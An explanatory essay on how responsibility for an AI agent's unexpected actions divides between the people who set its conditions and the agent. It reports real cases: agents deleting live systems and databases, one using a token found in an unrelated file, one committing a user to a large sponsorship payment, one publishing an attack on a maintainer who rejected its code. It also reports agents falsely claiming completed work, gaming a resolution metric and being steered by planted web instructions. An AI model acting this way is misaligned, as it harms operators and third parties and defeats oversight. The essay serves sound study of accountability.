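# Dividing responsibility between the people who set an AI system's conditions and the system that acts within them

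## Delegated actions and the two questions an unexpected one raises

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in steps such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A person hands over the task and sets the terms, and the agent picks the steps. Anything the agent does to carry out the task is a *delegated action*. Some delegated actions surprise that person, and some of those do damage. People then have to decide how much of the responsibility belongs to the way someone set up the task and how much to what the agent did. They also have to decide who answers for the agent's part, since nobody can fine a program or make it pay. An outage at Amazon in December 2025 raised both questions on a small scale.

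### An outage and two explanations of it

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which lets customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, track their AWS spending, failed in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, who said it lasted 13 hours. By their account, engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent Amazon launched in July 2025, make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which means tearing down the set-up the service runs on and rebuilding it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes Kiro as a service that turns prompts into detailed specifications and then into working code.

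According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

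Amazon publicly rebutted this, attributing the cause to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role (a named set of cloud permissions) that was broader than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts.

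The two accounts are compatible, although readers took them as rivals and Amazon plainly meant its own as a denial. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, while Amazon described what its permissions allowed it to do. A deletion requires both the permission and someone or something that uses it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon flatly contradicted the newspaper only about the other outage, which reportedly involved a different Amazon coding tool. It called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within the company. The report of the deletion also calls for some caution, since it rests on unnamed sources and Amazon's post-mortem was an internal document.

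The *conditions* are the goal, limits, access, information and supervision under which an AI system acts. *Execution* is the steps the system itself chooses and takes, whether or not they stay within the conditions. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets the conditions for a task. Some AI companies use that word only for businesses that run a system for others, but here it also covers private users. The *developer* is the company that built the model or the agent product. An *unexpected action* is one the operator did not foresee, though it may have been permitted or foreseeable. Kiro's permissions allowed the deletion, and if the senior employee was right, it was also foreseeable.

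Amazon was both operator and developer in the Kiro case, and the user worked for Amazon. "User error" is therefore an odd defence, because the company was responsible whether the fault lay with the user or the tool. Blaming the user protected the product, which Amazon also sells to its cloud customers.

More often the two are separate. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, when the agent began destroying the live site, including a database that held years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traced the deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He did not blame Anthropic. He wrote that he had "over‑relied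 on the AI agent" and, by leaving every step to it, had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. In both cases an agent had wide access and took a destructive step that nobody paused to approve, but here the operator blamed the conditions, unprompted and against his own interest. Such cases continue to occur. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported the loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

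Grigorev set the conditions alone, whereas at Amazon several people did. An engineer chose the task and worked under the over-broad role, which somebody had defined. The organisation let the change go ahead without a second signature, and Kiro's designers had picked its default settings. Management added pressure by closely tracking a target for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding every week, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times, as relayed by Sherwood News. The term "user error" attributes the incident to only one of these people.

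After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, which suggests that the fault lay with the company rather than the engineer or the agent. The Decoder thought the new rule was hard to reconcile with blaming user error. The rule is consistent with Amazon's claim that the conditions were wrong, but only the company can set a rule that binds every engineer. Amazon's engineers have since described a more cautious use of the same product. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in live systems, while an engineer decides what to do about its diagnosis. Of its tool calls, 96.9 percent only read data, and the team can add a check before the rest run. An agent that works this way has far less opportunity to delete anything.

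### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the quarrel over Kiro comes from people using "responsible" in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these senses with a story about a sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* reprints. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that his job gave him a duty to keep them safe. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it.

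Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. Capacity is the mental ability to understand and control what one does. Porter, Ryan and colleagues adapted the list for AI in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025). They assume that the people involved have capacity, and put moral responsibility in its place on the list.

*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues deliberately require only that a party be *a* cause, so nobody has to settle which cause mattered most. They use the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. For Kiro, on the newspaper's account, the set was roughly this: an engineer gave the agent the job, the role permitted deletion, no second person had to approve, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild. Together these were enough to take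 Cost Explorer down. The command would have failed without the broad role, and the service would have kept running if the agent had chosen a milder repair, so both the role and the choice are causes. The missing approval is less clearly a cause, since a hurried colleague might have approved the change without checking it.

The agent belongs in this set even if a person could have caused the same outcome manually, as Amazon said. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The rate of mistakes matters to whether a company should use agents at all, but it hardly helps explain what brought down one service in December.

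The company made the same distinction a few weeks later, after a run of outages on its shopping site. Amazon wrote in March 2026 that only one of them had involved AI tools, and that in that one "the cause was unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By the NESS test, the outdated wiki, the inaccurate advice and the engineer's trust in that advice were all causes. Amazon seems to have used "cause" to mean something closer to "fault". Its staff may have seen the matter differently at first. According to CNBC reporting that Nolan cites, an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

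*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that attach to a position. An AI system can have tasks but, in Porter and colleagues' view, no moral or legal duties. Kiro had the task of making certain changes, while AWS's engineers and managers kept the duty to keep Cost Explorer running. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for judging whether someone has assigned a role fairly: the role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The last criterion is relevant when a company tells its engineers both to use agents more and to check everything the agents do.

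*Liability* means exposure to legal sanction, either punishment or an order to pay compensation. It arises only after an actual harm. In negligence, the most common basis for liability in English-speaking legal systems, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Amazon reported no customer inquiries about the interruption, so there may have been nothing to compensate. Any claim would have had to be brought against Amazon or an individual, because Kiro is not a legal person in any country.

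Judging *moral responsibility* takes two steps. An outcome is attributable to people who helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care others could expect from them. If the Kiro outage was "entirely foreseeable", the people who let the agent work unattended meet the test of foresight. Whether they deserve blame depends on what AWS could fairly expect of them under rules that did not then require a second approval. Porter and colleagues exclude the agent because, they argue, an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise. Most philosophers reach the same conclusion, though not all would put it that way. When the people involved also fail the tests of control and foresight, researchers call this a *responsibility gap*.

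Nobody is morally responsible for an outcome without having helped to cause it, and much the same holds for liability, apart from complications such as an employer's liability for what employees do. But being a cause is never enough by itself for either. People easily forget this. NHS England has advised patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers hear blame in it. People can also deliberately exploit the ambiguity between these senses of responsibility to escape liability or blame, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) warned in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the preprint of the same paper.

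So a division of responsibility in one sense need not hold in another. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Investigators documented serious engineering failures at Uber that contributed to her death, but only the safety driver, who had also been negligent, was held criminally liable.

Ordinary judgment also distinguishes between similar senses of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that participants judging bail decisions assigned tasks, authority, power and obligation more to humans than to AI programs, by a statistically clear margin. They assigned causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability to both to a similar degree. This is evidence about opinion, from one setting, and participants assigned little liability to either. Their willingness to blame programs also conflicts with the view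 of Porter and colleagues that a program cannot be to blame, a disagreement that a survey cannot settle. Still, a statement such as "the operator was seventy percent responsible" means very little without specifying the sense of responsibility.

### Accountability, and when to divide

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave "accountability" a meaning that is narrower, and more useful here, than its frequent use as a synonym for responsibility. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A party can therefore be responsible in all four senses without being accountable, if nobody is in a position to question it, and it can also have to account for something and turn out to be blameless.

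Amazon has a forum of this sort inside the company, a review called Correction of Error, in which teams examine incidents and learn from them. The public sees less, since Amazon's incident page carries only about one full post-mortem a year by The Stack's count. After the Kiro outage, the public got a newspaper story based on anonymous employees and a rebuttal from Amazon's press office, but had no one who could demand the records and decide between them. Even with such a forum, an agent would fit badly into Bovens's scheme. It can produce an explanation on request, but no forum can make it bear a consequence, so some person or company has to stand in for it.

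*An Interactionist View of Accountability* also notes that accountability "basically takes place ex post", after the event, even when a forum has been watching throughout. By then, everyone knows the outcome and which answer would suit them. When Amazon explained an outage, it was also selling the tool that may have triggered it, and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times had already seen the outage happen.

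So an unexpected action raises two questions. The first is how to divide responsibility, in each sense of the word, between the people who set the conditions and the system that acted, and who takes on the system's share, since it can neither pay nor suffer. The second is whether to make that division after the damage, as Amazon and its critics did, or before the agent starts work.

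## What the operator sets, and what is left open

Anyone who hands a task to an agent has six choices to make: the goal, the limits, the agent's access, the information it gets, when it has to ask, and how closely someone watches. An operator can choose badly, or can fail to choose, which leaves the decision to the agent or a factory setting.

### The six conditions

The *goal* determines what counts as finished. Operators tend to state it as something they can measure, and the agent may then pursue the measure instead of the purpose behind it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) relay a Reddit user's account of a team that judged its customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix, a shortcut it found within a measure the operator had chosen. Operators should therefore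 state the purpose as well, and decide in advance how someone will check the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind go further in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They propose that people hand over a task only if they can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise split it into smaller tasks until they can.

*Limits* are what the agent may not do, spend or access. Together with the goal, they define its *scope of authority*, the range of acts the operator has allowed, expressly or by implication. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, advise small companies to write this down in a one-page "agent charter" that lists allowed and forbidden actions and names a human owner. But an agent may ignore written limits. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's IMDA for companies that use agents, therefore favors limits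 built into the system, such as blocking a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. An operator who protected something valuable with only a sentence in a prompt will struggle to blame the agent entirely for a breach.

*Access* covers the systems the agent can reach, what it may do there, and the identity it acts under. A common mistake is to give it a person's full permissions, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro. IMDA recommends the minimum access the task requires and a separate identity for each agent, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, it adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The Kiro outage suggests that this rule is not enough on its own, because the engineer's role already had too much access. For high-stakes systems, Tomašev and colleagues suggest permissions that expire with the task.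 An agent that passes work to a second agent should pass on only the access that work needs.

Poor information can make an agent seem to perform poorly. IMDA describes an agent, built by the Singapore company Cyber Sierra, that answers security questionnaires from a client's documents. Early versions gave inaccurate answers when the files held several versions of a document, some of them expired. The team reorganised the documents so that the agent would draw only on current ones, rather than adjusting the agent. Requests can also leave out information because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, experienced people misjudge what a less experienced worker knows. So the operator should keep the sources current and mention any unusual facts that an outsider could not guess.

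An *approval point* is a step where the system must stop and get a person's consent. IMDA would put one before high-stakes or irreversible actions, before unusual ones (such as a delivery route twice the median length), and wherever users want one, such as above a certain purchase price. Having too few lets the agent do damage unchecked, while having too many leads people to approve without reading. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy needs no approval to read files. Approval to edit them lasts for one session, and approval to run a system command can be permanent for a project. Because permanent approval also covers situations the person never considered, CodeBuddy can ask again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

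Approval also seems to move responsibility to the approver, but it should do so only if that person had the time, knowledge and information to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", an existing term for an arrangement in which someone without real control is there only to absorb liability. IMDA suggests auditing the approvers, since a low rejection rate or very quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. A low rejection rate may also mean that the agent performs well, so someone has to reread a sample of the decisions.

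*Monitoring* means checking on the agent while it works and afterwards. Its weakest form is reading the agent's own summary. One user in Mittal and colleagues' collection found that an agent had reported all 15 files done when one was not, and about a tenth of the failures they counted were false reports by agents about their own actions. The operator should look at the files or accounts themselves and be able to stop the agent. Agents can still act faster than an overseer can step in. Monitoring can keep a mistake from recurring a thousand times, but a single command can delete a database, and only limits and approval points offer much protection against that.

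### Why no instruction is complete

Even a careful operator who attends to all six conditions will leave gaps. Contracts between people have the same problem, and economists call a contract *incomplete* when it does not settle what happens in every situation that might arise. A contract to renovate a kitchen may not mention rotten pipes behind the wall, either because the parties did not think of them or because they thought negotiating over every remote possibility was not worth the effort. When a situation is not covered, it matters who decides what to do. By default the agent decides, because it is doing the work, but an approval point returns the decision to the operator.

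Some gaps in an operator's instructions come from the wording. People give agents short, high-level instructions, which leave the agents discretion that Mittal and colleagues call unavoidable. An operator who spelled out every step would have written an ordinary program. Even an instruction that was clear when the operator wrote it can leave gaps later, when an online service fails, a price jumps or more urgent work arrives halfway through a long task.

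Operators limit the length of their instructions because negotiating, specifying and verifying a task all take resources. Tomašev and colleagues call the combined total "delegation overhead". They would skip the elaborate procedure for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because it could take more resources than the task is worth. That is sensible advice, but it relies on the operator to recognise which tasks have little at stake.

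Suppose the office manager of a small firm gives an agent access to the company's email and card account and types, "Cancel the subscriptions we don't use." The agent could take this in at least three ways:

- "Use" means logging in. The agent cancels everything without a login in the past ninety days, including the backup service, which nobody logs into because it runs by itself.
- "We" means the people in the office. The agent keeps the backups but cancels the tax software, which only the outside accountant opens, once a year.
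- The manager wants to save money without disrupting anything. The agent draws up a list with prices and asks which subscriptions to cancel.

All three are consistent with the wording. The third is the safest, but it returns to the manager much of the work they were trying to hand off. In the first case, both parties contributed to the loss. The manager knew about the backups and did not mention them, while the agent could have worked out from the service's description why nobody logged in. The tax software is a harder case, because an agent that could not see the accountant's work could hardly have known, and the manager may have forgotten that the software existed.

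Every operator leaves hundreds of gaps, so leaving one cannot be a fault in itself. A fairer test is whether closing the gap would have taken little effort compared with the harm a wrong reading could do. The manager did badly by that test, because five more words, "show me the list first", would have closed the gap.

### What users report

Mittal and colleagues studied how such mismatches look to the people who delegate. They gathered 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and language models. A language model then picked out posts in which an agent had done a task in a way its user did not expect. The researchers excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They found 4,367 posts describing failures, just under 3 percent of the total, with 6,623 separate instances in 23 categories. Several categories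 bear directly on the operator's conditions:

| What the agent did, according to the user | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

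These are counts of complaints and do not measure how often agents fail. Coders dominate the communities, people post about what annoys them, and in a test against human readers the software missed about a third of the failures. The definition of failure matters more for dividing responsibility, because it covers any departure from what the user expected. An agent that "acted outside the task" may have overstepped a clear boundary or guessed wrongly about one the user never set, and the study does not establish who was at fault.

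The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. When asked to recall an example, only 36 described a specific failure of this kind. The researchers then showed each participant short scenarios for five of the 23 categories, and every category was familiar to at least one participant. Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories), and they considered consequential steps taken without asking both serious and hard to spot. They rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a five-point scale. This favours asking when in doubt, although participants were judging a single scenario, and needless questions do more harm when there are many of them because people stop reading them.

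Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, at 36 percent of the measures they described. People who had only imagined the failure were more inclined to change the agent's permissions. Experiencing a failure seems to make users more likely to choose the kind of limit that IMDA trusts least, perhaps because rewriting a prompt takes a minute. But users did turn to permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, which is encouraging.

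### Where to tighten the conditions

Operators cannot close every gap, so they have to choose which ones to close. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including its complexity, its duration, how much is at stake and how subjective success is. Two deserve the most weight. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. A draft email is reversible, but a sent email or an executed trade is not. *Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. Software tests can check code in seconds, but judging open-ended research takes an expert and a lot of time.

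People can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time. The manager could renew the backup service the next morning, but after a month the provider may have erased the files. A task that looks reversible deserves almost as much caution as an irreversible one if nobody will check it.

Tomašev and colleagues call for "liability firebreaks" at irreversible steps. At a firebreak, an agent in a chain must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the human for renewed authority. The first option requires someone with the money to cover the agent's liability, so only the second is useful to most operators today.

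The DeepMind framework is a proposal, and its creators have not tested it. Dayos, a company that IMDA presents as a case study, has put a similar idea into practice. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent with no engineer involved. The person who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and changes to live systems. Under that scheme, a job like the one Kiro had would have gone to a person. The case study reports that Dayos saves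 $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate, so it shows that a company can sort its tasks this way but not how well the sorting works.

### What Singapore and the EU expect of operators

Singapore was early to turn such advice into official guidance, though the guidance is not legally binding. Its digital ministry, MDDI, launched the framework in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

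IMDA starts from the premise that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It then divides the work inside the company. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may see, product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams set the baseline protections, and users follow the policies and report problems. IMDA concedes that constant human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale and that some risk always remains. It asks organisations to decide whether they can tolerate that risk, so someone has to take responsibility for accepting it.

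The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" systems, though they do not apply yet. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems in their work to follow the developer's instructions and give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. An overseer whom management expects to approve everything does not have the authority required. The organisations must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

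These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. According to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Many agents will still fall outside them. The stand-alone group includes systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so the rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that repairs a cost-tracking page. Private individuals who use an agent for their own affairs have no duties under Article 26.

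### What the developer has already told the model

When an instruction doesn't cover a situation, the agent relies on the behaviour its developer built into it. Tomašev and colleagues describe this using the *zone of indifference*, a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, which comply with any request inside it. In a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding at the top can then pass down the whole chain because no agent questions it. They want agents to recognise when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and to challenge it or ask a human. Human overseers have such a zone too, so asking a person helps only if that person is still paying attention.

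OpenAI sets rules for this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise a principle added in September 2025, that the model should act within "an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", which is compared to a consultant's scope of work for a client. The model may act only where it and the user have agreed, explicitly or implicitly, on the permitted actions, the intermediate goals and the costs. Under a companion principle, the model should prefer reversible steps, keep disruption small, and minimise and disclose anything irreversible. The notes for the latest listed revision, from August 2026, mention no change to either principle.

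Under the Spec, conditions can also come from sources other than the operator, so an agent may follow some that its operator has never seen. The Spec ranks instructions by source, and those from OpenAI and from a business that builds a product on the model outrank the user's. Since October 2025, it has also allowed a model in some cases to treat what it reads through its tools as having implied authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

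The Spec describes intended behaviour, which a model can fall short of, and the hardest word in it is "implicitly". Mateescu is stricter in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, arguing that neither passive use of a system nor broad acceptance of a platform's terms can authorise it to act for someone. Users must be able to determine which activities they are delegating and to withdraw the authority later. That would protect people from agents that act on default settings, but it would not have helped the office manager, who explicitly told the agent to cancel subscriptions. The Spec's preference for reversible steps would have pointed the agent towards the list. If it had cancelled the backups anyway, the manager and OpenAI could disagree about whether the manager had agreed to that.

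## How execution departs from the conditions

An agent that cancels a firm's backups may have followed its instructions exactly. Other agents have broken explicit instructions, worked towards something nobody wanted, or obeyed someone with no authority to instruct them. An investigator who knows which of these happened knows where to start looking for the fault, though it may lie elsewhere.

### Four kinds of unexpected action

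A *permitted harm* is damage caused by an action that the conditions allowed. By the newspaper's account, the engineer's role allowed the deletion that caused the Kiro outage, so the outage was a permitted harm. The operator is the first party to consider when assigning responsibility, because it could have withheld the permission. But a permission covers many acts that would be foolish in particular circumstances. Colleagues expect anyone with the power to delete a live system to try a milder repair first, and an agent that doesn't has executed the task badly.

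An agent uses *unauthorised means* when it pursues the operator's goal by a step outside its scope of authority, such as booking the right flight at twice the agreed price. This suggests that the problem lies in execution, since the operator wanted the result but not that way of getting it. But operators often leave the scope implicit, and an operator who gives an agent a payment card with no spending cap has helped make overspending possible.

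A *substituted goal* is one that the agent pursues in place of the operator's. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives an example based on lawsuits against the company Character Technologies. Over many conversations, a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm. Nothing the user asked for leads to this, so the facts suggest that responsibility lies with the system and the developer behind it. Responsibility can shift toward the operator if the operator supplied the new goal, for instance in a file describing the agent's personality, or let the agent rewrite its own instructions.

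*Outside prompting* occurs when someone other than the operator misleads the system into acting. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, the startup founder Bretton Auerbach gives the example of a shopping agent that lands on a fake website with instructions in large type to paste in a credit card number. The outsider is the obvious person to blame but may be impossible to find. People may then look to the operator, who gave the agent a card and let it visit strangers' websites, and to the developer, whose agent treated text on a web page as an order.

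### Yao's sorting rule

One incident can contain several of these, so Yao sorts the specific step that did the harm and not the incident as a whole. Yao writes about compensation for harm under American law, and thinks it futile for a court to look inside either party. An operator's intention is hard to prove from a one-line request, and nobody can yet read a neural network's internal workings well enough to settle a lawsuit. A court can, however, read the *interaction log*, the time-stamped record of instructions, permissions, approvals and system actions. Whoever applies the rule puts four questions to it:

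1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step "in ordinary means-end terms"?
3. Did the step fall within the system's declared capabilities and the permissions someone had granted?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or lies outside the user's ordinary environment.

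If a chain links the user's goal to a step that nobody authorised, the step counts as unauthorised means. If there is no chain, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim that it never put to the user, the agent has substituted a goal. Yao attaches a different legal doctrine to each result, so a substituted goal frees the user of responsibility altogether, while unauthorised means may leave the user with a share.

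A yes to the question about high-risk boundaries means that the system should have stopped for consent, whatever kind of action it was taking. Yao has no separate category for permitted steps that still did harm, and no question about outsiders. The rule is a proposal that Yao has not yet tested against decided cases.

### A sponsorship in Davos

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked an agent one evening in January to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had secured the slot, but it had also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. This went against Heyneman's original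 instructions, and he could not afford it. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

Sponsoring a conference is an ordinary way to get onto its stage, so the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. It was an unauthorised means because the payment was outside his instructions. Yao reaches the same result, adding that a step does not become a substituted goal merely by being unauthorised or harmful. The agent should have stopped and asked, since the sponsorship also committed Heyneman to a large payment without his consent.

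It is unclear whether the payment was unauthorised, because that depends on instructions the Times did not print. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, Tasklet, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Lee has an obvious interest in that explanation and was speaking generally, but it is plausible, because an order to get a slot conflicts with an order to spend nothing if only sponsors can still get slots.

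Even then the agent could have waited for Heyneman to wake up. Lee gave the Times similar advice, saying that a bot may draft any number of emails but should not send one without checking first. Responsibility for arranging that check depends on the product and its settings. Yao would hold the developer responsible if Tasklet let an agent accept payment terms with no spending cap and no request for confirmation. Heyneman would share responsibility if he had knowingly allowed the agent to make contracts or payments for him.

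### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into the software. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his reason, a policy that any new code must have a person behind it who can demonstrate understanding of the changes. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026).

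The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the statement on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set the agent up as a "social experiment" on OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent. Its main task was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to blog frequently, and when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

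Nobody has confirmed this. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. In the last two cases a person attacked Shambaugh, so there is little responsibility to divide. The rest of the analysis assumes that the operator told the truth.

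Yao divides the incident into three moments. When the operator handed over the task, nothing was wrong. When the agent wrote the attack, it moved towards a substituted goal, because neither the operator's instructions nor any facts a person had reviewed supported the content. When it published the attack, it took a step with legal consequences without confirmation, which is again a matter of means.

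Whether the attack should be attributed to the agent or to its conditions is less clear than Yao allows. Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the attack followed from the agent's task. It had to get its fixes accepted, he refused one, and it put pressure on him, as people also do. The agent's permissions are no clearer. The file describing its personality included the instruction "Don't stand down" and, after warnings not to be an asshole or leak private information, the line "Everything else is fair game". The agent arguably broke the rule about being an asshole, but it was using its blog and its GitHub account much as the operator had told it to.

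It is not certain who wrote those instructions. OpenClaw's standard personality file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had entered the text. If the agent added the line, it changed its own conditions, and comparing its conduct with the current file would show little about whether it departed from what the operator had set. An investigator would need to compare its conduct with the last version the operator knowingly accepted. But the operator chose to run a self-editing agent with hardly any supervision, and kept it running for six days after the attack. Yao thinks that an informed choice to let an agent act alone can increase the user's share of responsibility, but that permission to send replies does not extend to inventing accusations.

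### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for their bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how it lost this data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. Some login details did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do so, it searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

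The volume held both the live data and the backups, so both were deleted, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026).

The rule can partly handle PocketOS, although it is not one of Yao's cases. Crane's company had set a goal, but whether a chain connects that goal to the harmful step depends on how one describes the step. The same command deleted a test volume to clear a login problem, which is a drastic means to the goal, and deleted the company's live database, which did nothing for the test system. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced the action, especially when an angry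 customer asks for it. Still, nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had any aim except the repair, so "unauthorised means" fits better than "substituted goal".

The agent had permission in a technical sense, because Railway's system accepted the token. But Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. An electrician who finds the key to the safe in a kitchen drawer has access to the safe but no authority to open it. Whether the agent overstepped depends on its authority, while its access helps determine how much the operator contributed.

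Crane and Railway disagree about that contribution. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each gave complete control. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available, but admitted that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane's written limits also had a gap. The rule that the agent confessed to breaking forbade destructive "git commands", which alter the history of a code project, so it did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. No sensible engineer would have taken that as permission, but a limit on what the token could do would not have depended on the agent's judgment.

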